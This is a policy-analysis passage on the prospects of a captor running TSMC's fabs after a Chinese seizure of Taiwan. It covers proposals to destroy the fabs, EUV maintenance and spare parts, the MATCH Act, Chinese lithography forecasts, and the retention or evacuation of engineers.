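Some American strategists have wanted a more certain way to keep the fabs from China. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded.

McKinney and Harris believe that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought for it, so they want to deter Beijing by making victory damaging to China, without threatening a war between the two great powers. Chinese factories supplied only 6% of the chips used in China in 2020, so McKinney and Harris argue that losing TSMC would immobilise the country's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. Their plan also includes economic sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance and a refuge abroad for Taiwan's chip engineers.

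The threat works only if Beijing believes it. McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would trigger automatically once an invasion was confirmed, and public statements by Taiwan's leaders. They cite as a precedent Sweden's threat during the Second World War to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded.

Others have supported destroying the fabs for a different reason, to keep them out of Chinese hands if deterrence fails. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later nominated as under secretary of defense for policy, wrote in February 2024 that "disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes" if China is taking over Taiwan. He did not want to leave this to Taiwan's government or military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, compared the idea to Britain's sinking of the French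 fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*.

The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that an embargo would make demolition unnecessary, as the Taiwanese security chief Chen Ming-tong did in 2022. Chen predicted that a captured hen would lay no "golden eggs", a remark that Yadav and Reason quote in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre. This argument answers Colby and O'Brien well if the embargo holds and the fabs fail quickly without support, but it does not address McKinney and Harris, who want to deprive China of chips it already buys and do not expect it to gain a technological windfall.

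Their critics doubt that losing those chips would dissuade China's leaders. Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued that the loss would be minor beside the other economic damage of a war. Cliff (2022) agrees in *Broken Nest*, a podcast from the same war college. He notes that China's yearly exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion, nearly 5% of its economy, and that a war would probably end that trade. He adds that China's leaders value unification mainly as a symbol, so outsiders can't calculate how much loss they would accept to achieve it. Cliff still thinks the proposal deserves attention, because anything that makes an attack more damaging to China helps to deter it.

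Taiwan also has little reason to carry out the threat. The fabs are central to its economy, and it would have to destroy them while it might still hope to win or be rescued. Yadav and Reason think its leaders would more likely wait to see how the war went. An automatic mechanism would remove that choice, but the leaders would first have to agree to install it. In 2023 Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said he would not tolerate an American attempt to destroy the plants, according to Tom's Hardware.

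Talking about the plan may do harm even if nobody carries it out. In early 2023 Chinese state media and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of having a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that such talk helps Beijing portray the United States as an untrustworthy partner and could weaken the will to resist. Yadav and Reason add that Taiwan might read American advice to destroy its fabs as a sign that little other help was coming. The United States would also have less material reason to fight for the island once the fabs were gone. McKinney and Harris accept that destroying the fabs would do great economic damage but consider it much smaller than the damage from a great-power war.

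Destruction would rule out any later production at the site. An embargo would have to last as long as the captor kept trying to restart production, but it would leave buildings and machines that their owner might repair if China withdrew. Neither option would help much against a coerced share purchase, because there would be no invasion to trigger the threat.

The fabs might also be wrecked unintentionally. Tom's Hardware expects China to try hard to shield them from the fighting, but China could not protect everything they rely on. A 13-minute power cut once disrupted production at Yokkaichi for weeks.

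### Stocks a captor could use at once

Even if the fabs never ran again, a captor would gain what was already in them. Finished accelerators would be the most useful, since they need only servers and a data centre. There may not be many, because TSMC makes chips to order. Tested dies and memory stacks waiting at the packaging plants would be the next most useful, if the captor could run the packaging lines.

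TSMC held about 90 days of inventory in early 2024, up from 85 a quarter earlier, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q1 FY2024 Earnings Call*. The figure compares the value of all stock, including raw materials and unfinished wafers, with the cost of what the company sells, so it doesn't mean TSMC had three months of finished chips. Since an advanced wafer spends months in production, unfinished wafers probably make up most of the total.

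The wafers closest to completion would be worth the most. In the last weeks of production, a fab mostly adds the upper layers of wiring, whose coarser patterns do not need EUV. A captor could finish some of these wafers even if the EUV machines were off, as long as the other machines worked and the wafers had not spoiled. Wafers at earlier stages would need nearly the whole fab.

The fab in the earlier example finishes 10,000 wafers of AI dies a month and has 40,000 in progress, about 10,000 of them within a month of completion. If those 10,000 all survived and the yield stayed at 45%, they would provide dies for about 144,000 accelerators with two dies each. At eight memory stacks per accelerator, the captor would need about 1.15 million stacks, more than seven months' supply at the 160,000 a month assumed earlier. It could still store the dies and use them as memory arrived, much as Huawei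 did with its stock of TSMC-made dies. If half of the wafers spoiled, or half carried phone chips, the number of accelerators would halve.

Spare parts let machines run longer. A captor would find some in the fabs' storerooms and could take more from machines on idle lines. But each spare can replace only one broken part, and taking parts from idle machines leaves fewer machines to restart later.

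All of this is a one-off gain. Once the captor has packaged the last die and fitted the last part, it can add nothing more unless the fabs or other plants at home produce more dies and parts.

The captor's gain would be offset by the loss of accelerators it would otherwise have bought. The Trump administration has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, according to The Economist, and an invasion would almost certainly end those sales. If the captured stock yielded 144,000 accelerators and China lost imports of 12,000 accelerators of equivalent performance a month, the lost imports would cancel the gain after a year.

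## Servicing and replacing the machines

Captured stocks would run out, so a captor would have to keep TSMC's machines working for years to go on making accelerators. Most of the machines come from companies that would stop sending parts or engineers. The EUV machines would be the hardest to maintain, because only ASML makes them and some of their parts wear out in normal use.

### How an EUV machine works and wears

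EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the light in the best DUV machines. A shorter wavelength prints finer patterns, following a relationship called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Strategic report* explains:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ covers the rest of the process. With k₁ at 0.3, a standard EUV machine (NA 0.33) prints features of about 12 nm in one exposure. An immersion DUV machine keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises its NA to 1.35, and prints features of about 43 nm.

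The machine makes EUV light from molten tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, where a carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons and give off EUV light. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it through a point called the intermediate focus into the rest of the machine.

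Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel in a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors where a DUV machine uses lenses. Several mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, which is also a mirror. More mirrors project a reduced image of the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer sit on separate moving stages, which have to stay aligned to within a few nanometres. ASML's NXE:3800E can process 220 wafers an hour.

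Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, so after ten reflections less than 3% is left. If every mirror reflected 68%, the wafer would receive a quarter less light, and the machine would have to expose each wafer for longer.

Parts near the plasma wear fastest. Tin lands on the collector mirror, and although hydrogen gas removes most of it, the mirror gradually loses reflectivity. The source fires about 130 billion times a month, once per droplet. If the collector lost an assumed 0.1% of its reflectivity per billion droplets, it would lose 13% in a month. A captor could keep using a dirty collector for a while, because it only slows the machine down. The droplet generator also runs out of tin, and its fine nozzle can clog, which stops production. ASML and its customers rarely publish how long such parts last, so any estimate of how soon a captured machine would stop is partly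 guesswork.

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). ASML had 5,100 suppliers across all its products in 2025. Zeiss, a German company, makes the EUV mirrors in a subsidiary that works only for ASML, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. The light source comes from Cymer, an American firm that ASML bought in 2013. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

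Whoever seized a plant would also lose ASML's repair service. In 2025 ASML reused 90% of the parts returned from customers' fabs and its own factory, so a large share of the spare parts supply depends on customers sending worn parts back.

### What service engineers do

ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time field service engineers at their customers' fabs to carry out preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. A new part rarely works at full precision straight away, so engineers have to align it, run test wafers and adjust the settings until the machine matches the others on the line.

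Some servicing happens remotely. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a bill to restrict servicing in China, defines servicing to include diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustments, whether done in person or remotely. ASML's support engineers also use AI to diagnose machines and make preventive maintenance more efficient, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*. A captor would probably lose that help when the connection to ASML ended.

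ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose 26.2% in 2025 to €8.2 billion, a quarter of its total sales. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth to a larger number of installed machines, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades of EUV machines. Because it includes upgrades, the €8.2 billion overstates what customers spend just to keep machines running. But ASML was also still spending research money to increase the share of time its installed EUV machines are ready for use, so they evidently still need a good deal of attention even with their maker's full support.

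TSMC's own equipment engineers do some of the maintenance and have presumably watched much of the rest. A captor's prospects of keeping the machines running would depend heavily on how many of those engineers stayed.

### Etching, deposition and inspection machines

Etching and deposition also erode or coat the inside of the machine's chamber, so engineers regularly clean it and replace linings, seals and pumps. These parts are generally much easier to copy than an EUV mirror.

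China could also replace some of the machines. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition technology is at or near the level that advanced chips require, but the machines might process fewer wafers an hour, and their makers could not quickly replace whole fleets of Tokyo Electron equipment. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

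A fab that lost its inspection machines might keep producing chips, but engineers would notice faults later. ASML's newest electron-beam inspection machine can reveal defects up to a month and a half before the electrical tests at the end of the line. Other machines measure how well each layer lines up with the one below and send corrections to the lithography machines. Without these corrections, layers would gradually drift out of alignment, and the fab might ruin many wafers before engineers noticed.

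### Would the machines stop within a year?

ChinaTalk reports that some experts, whom it doesn't name, believe the machines in China's most advanced fabs would be inoperable within a year without ASML and Tokyo Electron. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) makes the weaker claim that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source. A fab with deteriorating yields still makes chips, and a captor short of memory might tolerate low yields for a long time. Both claims also concern fabs in mainland China, which have no EUV machines. EUV machines are more fragile, and unnamed officials told Bloomberg that they quickly fail without spare parts.

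ChinaTalk doubts that losing service would halt Chinese fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local service engineers in China, and toolmakers often use subcontractors. If the two companies left, Chinese fabs could hire the same people at higher pay, but they would lose the specialists whom ASML sends from the Netherlands for certain jobs. ASML's staff in Taiwan probably include many local people too. After an invasion, however, some would have fled and others might refuse to work, so whoever seized the plants would be less able to count on keeping them than a fab in Shanghai would.

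SMIC's experience is also direct evidence against the one-year claim. American toolmakers have been unable to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs since the 2022 withdrawal, yet SMIC still makes AI processors for Huawei. But SMIC has since had help from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and may have obtained smuggled parts, so we can infer little from its experience about losing every supplier at once.

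ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem than labour. Unauthorised manufacturers already sell copies of many parts, often made from leaked designs, but they are unlikely to supply the hardest EUV components. For those, whoever seized the plants would depend on the spares in TSMC's storerooms and parts removed from other machines.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how long such a supply could last. Take one part that wears out after L months of use. A captor has N machines, whose parts have on average half of their life left, and S unused spares. Until all of these parts wear out, the captor can run its machines for a total of

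N × L / 2 + S × L machine-months

Suppose the country that seized the plants has 100 EUV machines, just under a third of the 314 that ASML counted worldwide in 2026, and 50 spares of a part that lasts six months. It would have enough parts for 600 machine-months of operation. Running all 100 machines would use them up in six months. Running only six machines at a time, and taking parts from the rest, would make them last 100 months, or more than eight years.

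Six machines could be enough for a useful amount of production. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a machine averages 50 wafers an hour, each machine could handle 1,800 wafers a month, and six could handle nearly 11,000. The assumed speed is less than a quarter of the NXE:3800E's rated speed, to allow for slower exposures and breakdowns. The total is about the capacity of the fab in the earlier examples, which at a good yield made far more processor dies than the assumed memory supply could use.

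This estimate is optimistic. It covers only one part, and the scarcest part would set the limit. If that part lasted only a month, the six machines would run for about 17 months. Parts from one generation of machine may not fit another, and some would not survive removal. With so few machines running, a single fault that nobody could repair would cut output by a sixth. Most importantly, someone has to be able to install and align the parts.

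The one-year claim is therefore plausible if the captor tried to run TSMC's whole EUV fleet, but much less so if it settled for a small part of TSMC's output and had kept enough skilled engineers.

### Why DUV lines should last longer

A DUV machine gets its light from an excimer laser, which sends an electrical discharge through a gas mixture. The most advanced type uses argon and fluorine. There is no tin plasma to splash onto the optics, and the light passes through air and glass, so the machine doesn't need all-mirror optics or a large vacuum chamber. Parts of the laser do wear out, and Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply replacements. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese alternative.

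Lithography machines of this older kind can last for decades. About 95% of the systems that ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s. About ten years ago, ASML began a programme to keep the PAS 5500s running, because suppliers had stopped making some of the parts and experienced engineers were retiring. The programme was set up to redesign electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer components. Since even ASML needed to reverse-engineer parts, a captor would need to do more of it, but the programme suggests that this can work.

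China has far more experience with DUV than with EUV. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs own at least 340 DUV machines, a fleet that has more than doubled since the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. A captor could therefore bring engineers, spare parts and whole machines from the mainland to maintain TSMC's DUV lines. It could not do the same for EUV, because export controls have kept complete EUV machines out of China.

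DUV machines print most of the layers even on chips that need EUV, so a captor would have to maintain both kinds to make current accelerators. With DUV machines alone, it would have to use the multiple-exposure method that SMIC uses for Huawei's Ascend 950. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put that method's yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. David Dai of Bernstein says China's chip makers can't shrink their chips any further with these tools.

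### The MATCH Act

The US Congress is debating how much Chinese fabs depend on foreign service. The Netherlands and Japan still allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to maintain machines in advanced Chinese fabs, including machines the companies can no longer sell there. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to end this maintenance.

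The original House bill would give allied governments 150 days, extendable once by 90 days, to adopt controls equivalent to America's. If they didn't, the United States would impose the controls itself on any machine that contained or depended on American technology. Officials would have to refuse licences for supplying or servicing machines at covered facilities, mainly Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The bill would also stop sales of immersion DUV machines to almost anyone in China, and it would expire after five years.

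Lawmakers later dropped a nationwide ban on a type of low-temperature etching machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. They kept the restrictions on five Chinese firms (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei). Those restrictions also cover spare parts and technical support for machines already installed.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports another concession, from December 2026. The MATCH Act would no longer ban toolmakers from servicing restricted machines, but they would need American permission. The same week, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval Congress needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law.

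Chinese companies have already stockpiled many of the machines they need, so a ban on new sales would take years to have much effect, which strengthens the case for a servicing ban. The Dutch government rejects the bill and insists on making its own export decisions. Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could cut ASML's revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. Based on 2025 sales, that would be about €4.7 billion. This is more than half of what ASML earned from service and upgrades worldwide, so the estimate probably includes lost machine sales.

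A lithography veteran cited by Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein thinks a ban would backfire. They expect that the machines would probably pass to the Chinese lithography company Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. ChinaTalk expects a ban to have a substantial effect but not to stop Chinese chipmaking. It also points out that the bill doesn't make clear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers for ASML's machines.

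The wording could also matter for a captured fab. Under the original bill, a plant in Taiwan would become a covered facility if one of the five named firms ever owned it, controlled it or directed its production. TSMC's fab in Nanjing would lose its exemption if a foreign company no longer owned and operated it. After an invasion, Washington would almost certainly impose new restrictions, however this bill was interpreted. But a coerced share purchase by other Chinese investors might fall outside the bill, unless American officials decided that the investors and the named firms were under common control.

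### Building replacement machines

China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that China planned about five for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, while ASML makes 130 a year. The article identifies the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back production, according to a summary on Slashdot. At 20 a year, China would need 17 years to replace the roughly 340 DUV machines already in its fabs before it could spare any for Taiwan.

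The Swiss bank UBS thinks China could make immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years but is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

Low and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project and The Substrate in June 2026, are more cautious about DUV. They forecast when chip makers will use Chinese machines in large-scale commercial production, at 7 nm for immersion DUV and at 5 nm for EUV. They use two methods. In one, they take the time the world industry needed to get from its first efforts to that milestone and add it to the date China's efforts began. In the other, they match China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and add the time ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to the milestone.

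| Milestone | Method | Chinese starting point | Years added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | Whole industry | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion DUV at 7 nm | Matching machine | 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Whole industry | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV at 5 nm | Matching machine | 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

For example, the industry's first experimental DUV machine dates from 1988, and TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm 30 years later, in 2018. SMEE, China's main lithography company at the time, started in 2002, so a 30-year gap would end in 2032. For EUV, Low and colleagues judge that China's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC used EUV for commercial 5 nm production in 2020, 12 to 14 years after those machines.

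These forecasts rely almost entirely on the history of one company. They also assume that China will take as long as the pioneers did, although it can skip some of the steps that took them time. TSMC reached 7 nm only in 2018, partly because the industry had spent decades working through older nodes. ASML tried xenon to fuel its light source before it chose tin. Low and colleagues treat the dates as a starting point and discuss what might shift them. Espionage, recruitment of former ASML employees, state money and AI tools could speed China up, while inexperienced suppliers and chip makers' reluctance to test inferior machines could slow it down.

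The news of China's DUV production came a month after the forecast and makes the earlier DUV dates more likely. It is consistent with the forecast, because a factory can ship machines years before chip makers use them to make 7 nm chips in quantity. This lag also partly explains why UBS differs from Low and colleagues. They largely agree on EUV, and neither expects Chinese EUV machines to be in commercial use before the second half of the 2030s.

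The EUV prototype, which Reuters revealed in December 2025, comes from a government project in which Huawei is apparently closely involved. Its builders used parts from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand through intermediaries. Low and colleagues say it can produce some EUV light but is far from making working chips.

In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a separate EUV light source with an output of more than 15 watts. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019 and has since made much more powerful ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The real difference is probably larger. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, after the collector has gathered the light. Langdao's source converts just over 2% of the energy from a 1,000-watt laser into EUV light, or about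 20 watts in total, so its 15 watts is probably the power at the plasma. Only some of that would reach the rest of a machine.

Langdao says its light source can run continuously for more than 100 hours, or about four days, but a fab runs all month. The company expects to take three to five years to commercialise the technology. Cymer and ASML needed about six years to get from 11 watts to 125–150 watts, which was still too little for high-volume production. Even with a finished light source, China would need precise mirrors, stages and alignment systems to build a lithography machine, and it has hardly any suppliers for them.

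### What captured machines would add

The builders of the Chinese prototype relied on salvaged ASML parts, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart and copy them. But people involved said the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. Seizing TSMC could provide dozens of complete, recent machines, their software and fault records, and people who had operated them for years.

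Complete machines would be especially useful for testing. An engineer could replace one ASML part with a Chinese copy, leave the rest unchanged and see how well the machine printed. Low and colleagues stress that toolmakers improve their machines by working closely with capable fabs on real wafers, and Chinese toolmakers have had little chance to do that. A captured TSMC line, if it still worked, would give them such a fab to work with.

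Engineers cannot learn how to make a part just by examining a finished one. They can measure the shape of a Zeiss mirror and analyse its coating, but they would still have to learn to polish and coat one to the same precision, which took Zeiss decades.

The matching-machine method roughly estimates how much time a captor could save. ASML introduced its current main EUV platform in 2013, seven years before TSMC's commercial 5 nm production. If China seized machines in 2028 and they brought its programme to where ASML was in 2013, the same pace would give it commercial machines of its own in 2035, two to four years earlier than the method forecasts without a seizure. China would still have to keep the captured machines running for those seven years. By the parts calculation, it could do that only if it ran just a few of them and the scarcest part lasted about five months or more.

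But China would not have to copy the whole machine in that time. Making its own droplet generator or learning to clean and recoat collectors could keep captured machines running long before it could build one of its own. Work on light sources like Langdao's may help with maintenance before it helps with building new machines, since the source contains many of the parts that wear out fastest.

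## Process knowledge and the people who hold it

An invader with working machines and enough spare parts would still need to know how to run TSMC's process on them. Part of that knowledge is stored on servers, and the invader might capture it intact. The rest is in the heads of engineers, who can leave, refuse to work or work badly.

### What the files contain

The settings in the process recipe include gas flow, pressure, temperature and time. Control software makes small corrections during production. If a machine deposits a film slightly too thick, for example, the software can lengthen the next etch to compensate. The fab also keeps a history of every wafer, including the machines it went through, their sensor readings, the defects inspection found and the tests each die failed.

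These files would save a captor years of work. According to TSMC's transcript, C.C. Wei said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology, build the capacity and bring it to volume production, with "no shortcuts". A captor with the 3 nm files would already have the results of the development work.

But the files describe the machines as they were on the day they stopped. Each machine has its own corrections, which keep it matched to the others on the line, and a shutdown or a replacement part can make those corrections wrong.

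Engineers also learn things they rarely write down. Software raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit, but many alarms are harmless, and some damaging changes never trigger one. An experienced engineer knows which alarms can wait and which slow drifts will soon ruin wafers. TSMC's huge register of trade secrets suggests it tries hard to record what its staff know, but people tend to leave out what everyone on their shift already knows.

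Some of the records may also be wrong. Five American former employees of TSMC told the news site Rest of World that engineers sometimes falsified or cherry-picked data to please managers or get their work done. The site interviewed more than 20 current and former TSMC workers in 2024. The five were mostly unhappy ex-employees, and TSMC could hardly reach its yields if its data were generally unreliable. Still, a newcomer with only the database would find it harder to spot a doubtful figure than someone who knew the people who entered it.

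### How engineers trace a fault

Suppose the yield of an AI die drops from 45% to 30%. The failed dies form a ring near the edge of the wafer, and electrical tests point to broken connections between two layers of wiring. That narrows the search for the cause to the few dozen steps that form those connections, but each step may run on several machines.

Engineers next look for a machine that the bad wafers have in common. Say the process has 1,000 steps, and at each one a wafer can go through any of eight chambers. If four bad wafers from different batches took random routes, the chance that they all used the same chamber at a given step is

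(1/8)³ = 1 in 512

Across 1,000 steps, about two such coincidences would occur, so the engineers could easily blame the wrong chamber. With eight bad wafers, the chance of a coincidence at each step drops to one in two million, so a false match anywhere in the process becomes very unlikely.

A captor with the wafer histories and a good statistician could do this part. But wafers in the same batch usually go through the same machines, so 25 bad wafers from one batch provide little more evidence than one would. A small producer would have fewer batches to compare. If it ran just one chamber at each step to save spare parts, the method would fail, because good and bad wafers would have gone through the same chambers.

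Suppose the comparison points to one etching chamber whose sensor readings all look normal. The engineers cut open a failed die and see under an electron microscope that the etched holes near the wafer's edge stop short of the metal below. The cause could be a worn part, a badly centred wafer, an edge that is too cool or residue on the chamber wall. Someone who has looked after the chamber for years might remember that the holes came out shallow once before, just after a technician replaced the ring that surrounds the wafer, and would check the ring first. A newcomer would have to test the possible causes one by one.

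Trial wafers might confirm the repair within days. Meanwhile, the engineers have to decide whether to scrap the wafers that already went through the bad chamber, and whether this fault matters more than the others they could be working on.

Engineers at SMIC, China's largest foundry, do this kind of work every day. They would bring those skills to a captured fab, but they would lack experience with TSMC's particular processes and machines. The gap would be widest in EUV, which SMIC has never used in production.

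### Staff who leave, refuse or stay

A captor would not need TSMC's whole workforce, which Yadav and Reason put at about 73,000 people. TSMC's Arizona site had about 3,000 employees in May 2025, when one fab was in production and others were under construction, so a captor might be able to run a single fab with around 4% of the total. But that group would need the right mix of expertise, because a fab with plenty of lithography engineers would soon run into problems if nobody there understood its etching machines.

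Taiwan News predicts that many staff would flee or die in an invasion. Many others would probably stay, because they have families and homes in Taiwan or because fighting had closed the ports and airports. After a coerced share purchase, far fewer people would have reason to leave at once, although some might resign.

Soldiers can force engineers to come to work much more easily than they can force them to work well. Small lapses across many steps can ruin the yield of large AI dies, and an engineer who ignored a drift in the process or investigated the wrong fault could pass it off as an honest mistake. Yadav and Reason think engineers might go further and disable equipment on their own initiative, even if Taiwan's government had decided against sabotage. They mention contaminating the optics of EUV machines and tampering with mask production as possible methods.

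Even without sabotage, reluctant staff would probably produce less. TSMC's engineers work 12-hour days and sometimes weekends, according to Rest of World. It also quotes the company's founder, Morris Chang, as saying that a machine that breaks down at 1 a.m. will be fixed the next morning in the United States but at 2 a.m. in Taiwan. Wayne Chiu, a former TSMC engineer, said in The New York Times' *Inside Taiwanese Chip Giant, a U.S. Expansion Stokes Tensions* (2023) that the most difficult thing about making wafers "is not technology". He had lost interest in moving abroad for the company because he expected to have to do extra work to make up for American hires. Engineers like him would probably not work the same hours for an occupying army.

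The captor could respond by putting SMIC engineers in charge of each shift, comparing results between teams and paying bonuses for good yield. Supervisors who understood the work would catch crude sabotage, but they would find it harder to detect a lack of effort, because final yield figures arrive months later, after many people have handled each wafer.

China might get more from TSMC's engineers by paying them than by threatening them. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of former TSMC specialists at Huawei, in fields such as etching, lithography and yield engineering, and others at the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. They moved voluntarily in peacetime, mostly from TSMC's plants in China, so their moves are weak evidence of what engineers in an occupied Taiwan would do. But the Soviet Union got useful work from captured German specialists after 1945, and it would be rash to assume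 that China could get none from TSMC's staff.

### Proposals to evacuate the engineers

Some American and Taiwanese plans therefore focus on moving the people. Taiwan News describes an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that proposes a modern version of Operation Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States at the end of the Second World War. American and Taiwanese officials would prepare to fly the top chip engineers out quietly if war looked imminent.

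Yadav and Reason examine a similar plan, which they call a boatlift. They think evacuating everyone is impractical, so Taiwan would have to choose a small group with rare knowledge of production methods. They suggest Japan and South Korea as destinations because both are close and have the infrastructure to receive the engineers.

Transporting a small group might be feasible. If 5,000 engineers each took three relatives, 67 flights of 300 passengers could carry them. Moving all 73,000 employees with three relatives each would take more than 970 flights. The smaller airlift could be finished in days, but only if it started before China closed the airspace. Yadav and Reason stress that a quick takeover would leave no time for it.

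Deciding whom to evacuate would be harder. The people who matter most in a crisis may be senior technicians who are unknown outside their own department. Yadav and Reason also warn that an evacuation would achieve less if specialists from companies like SMIC could replace those who left. Those specialists probably couldn't replace EUV process engineers, at least at first, so it would be sensible to put EUV process engineers near the top of the list.

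If the engineers left, Taiwan would also lose chip production while it needed money to fight, and if it won, some of them might stay abroad in better jobs. Their departure before any attack might convince the public and Beijing that the government expected to lose. For these reasons, Yadav and Reason think the plan is unlikely to be carried out.

Taiwan News raises the more basic objection that both the evacuation plan and the proposal to destroy the fabs assume China's leaders would invade to get the chip industry, when they care far more about holding on to power. That is a good reason to doubt that an evacuation would deter an invasion, but the engineers would be just as useful to China if it invaded for other reasons.

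### TSMC's move to Arizona

When an owner moves a process to a new plant, it can send its own engineers, share every file and call on its suppliers. These transfers give a rough idea of how long a captor would need if it had to assemble a new workforce, although it would not have to build the plant.

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021, according to the IET's engineering magazine, and planned to start 4 nm production there in 2024. AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) reports that the first of several hundred American recruits also arrived in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in April 2021 for 12 to 18 months of training.

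The training was less thorough than its length suggests. Some recruits told Rest of World that they mostly watched and rarely got to handle a problem themselves. One compared it to watching a teacher solve 500 maths problems on the board and then having to take the test. Nearly all conversation at the fab was in Mandarin and Taiwanese, and many trainees relied on Google Translate. Engineers from mainland China would understand the Mandarin, so language would hinder a transfer to a Chinese captor less than it hindered the Arizona recruits.

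The first machines arrived at TSMC's Arizona site in December 2022. In July 2023 the company postponed production to 2025, which Mark Liu attributed to an "insufficient amount of skilled workers" to install them. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) reports that TSMC sent hundreds of people from Taiwan who knew its fabs. Quartz, citing Nikkei Asia, put the number at more than 500. Construction unions questioned the explanation and suspected TSMC of wanting cheaper labour. In early 2024 about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

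Volume production at TSMC's Arizona fab started in the last quarter of 2024, 42 to 44 months after construction began and about two years after the first machines arrived. TSMC's annual report calls this "earlier than scheduled", which is true only of the revised schedule. Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg report that early yields in Arizona were higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan.

TSMC's manufacturing process transferred well to Arizona. Installing the machines and finding people to run them took much longer than getting a good yield, and TSMC staffed the plant largely by bringing people from Taiwan. Output in 2024 depended mainly on these engineers, according to World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the company's training programmes. By May 2025 Americans made up more than half of the staff. Most of the remaining Taiwanese were there temporarily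 to train new employees, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025).

The second fab, for 3 nm chips, should reach volume production faster than the first. TSMC was installing its machines by mid-October 2026, UDN reported, and it expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Meeting that date would mean going from the first machines to volume output in roughly 9 to 14 months, about half as long as at the first fab. This fits a Nikkei report, carried in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), that a plant can need up to a year after its machines are in place to qualify the production lines and increase output. The Arizona site now has experienced staff, and by December 2026 it employed more than 3,500 people, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*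 (2026).

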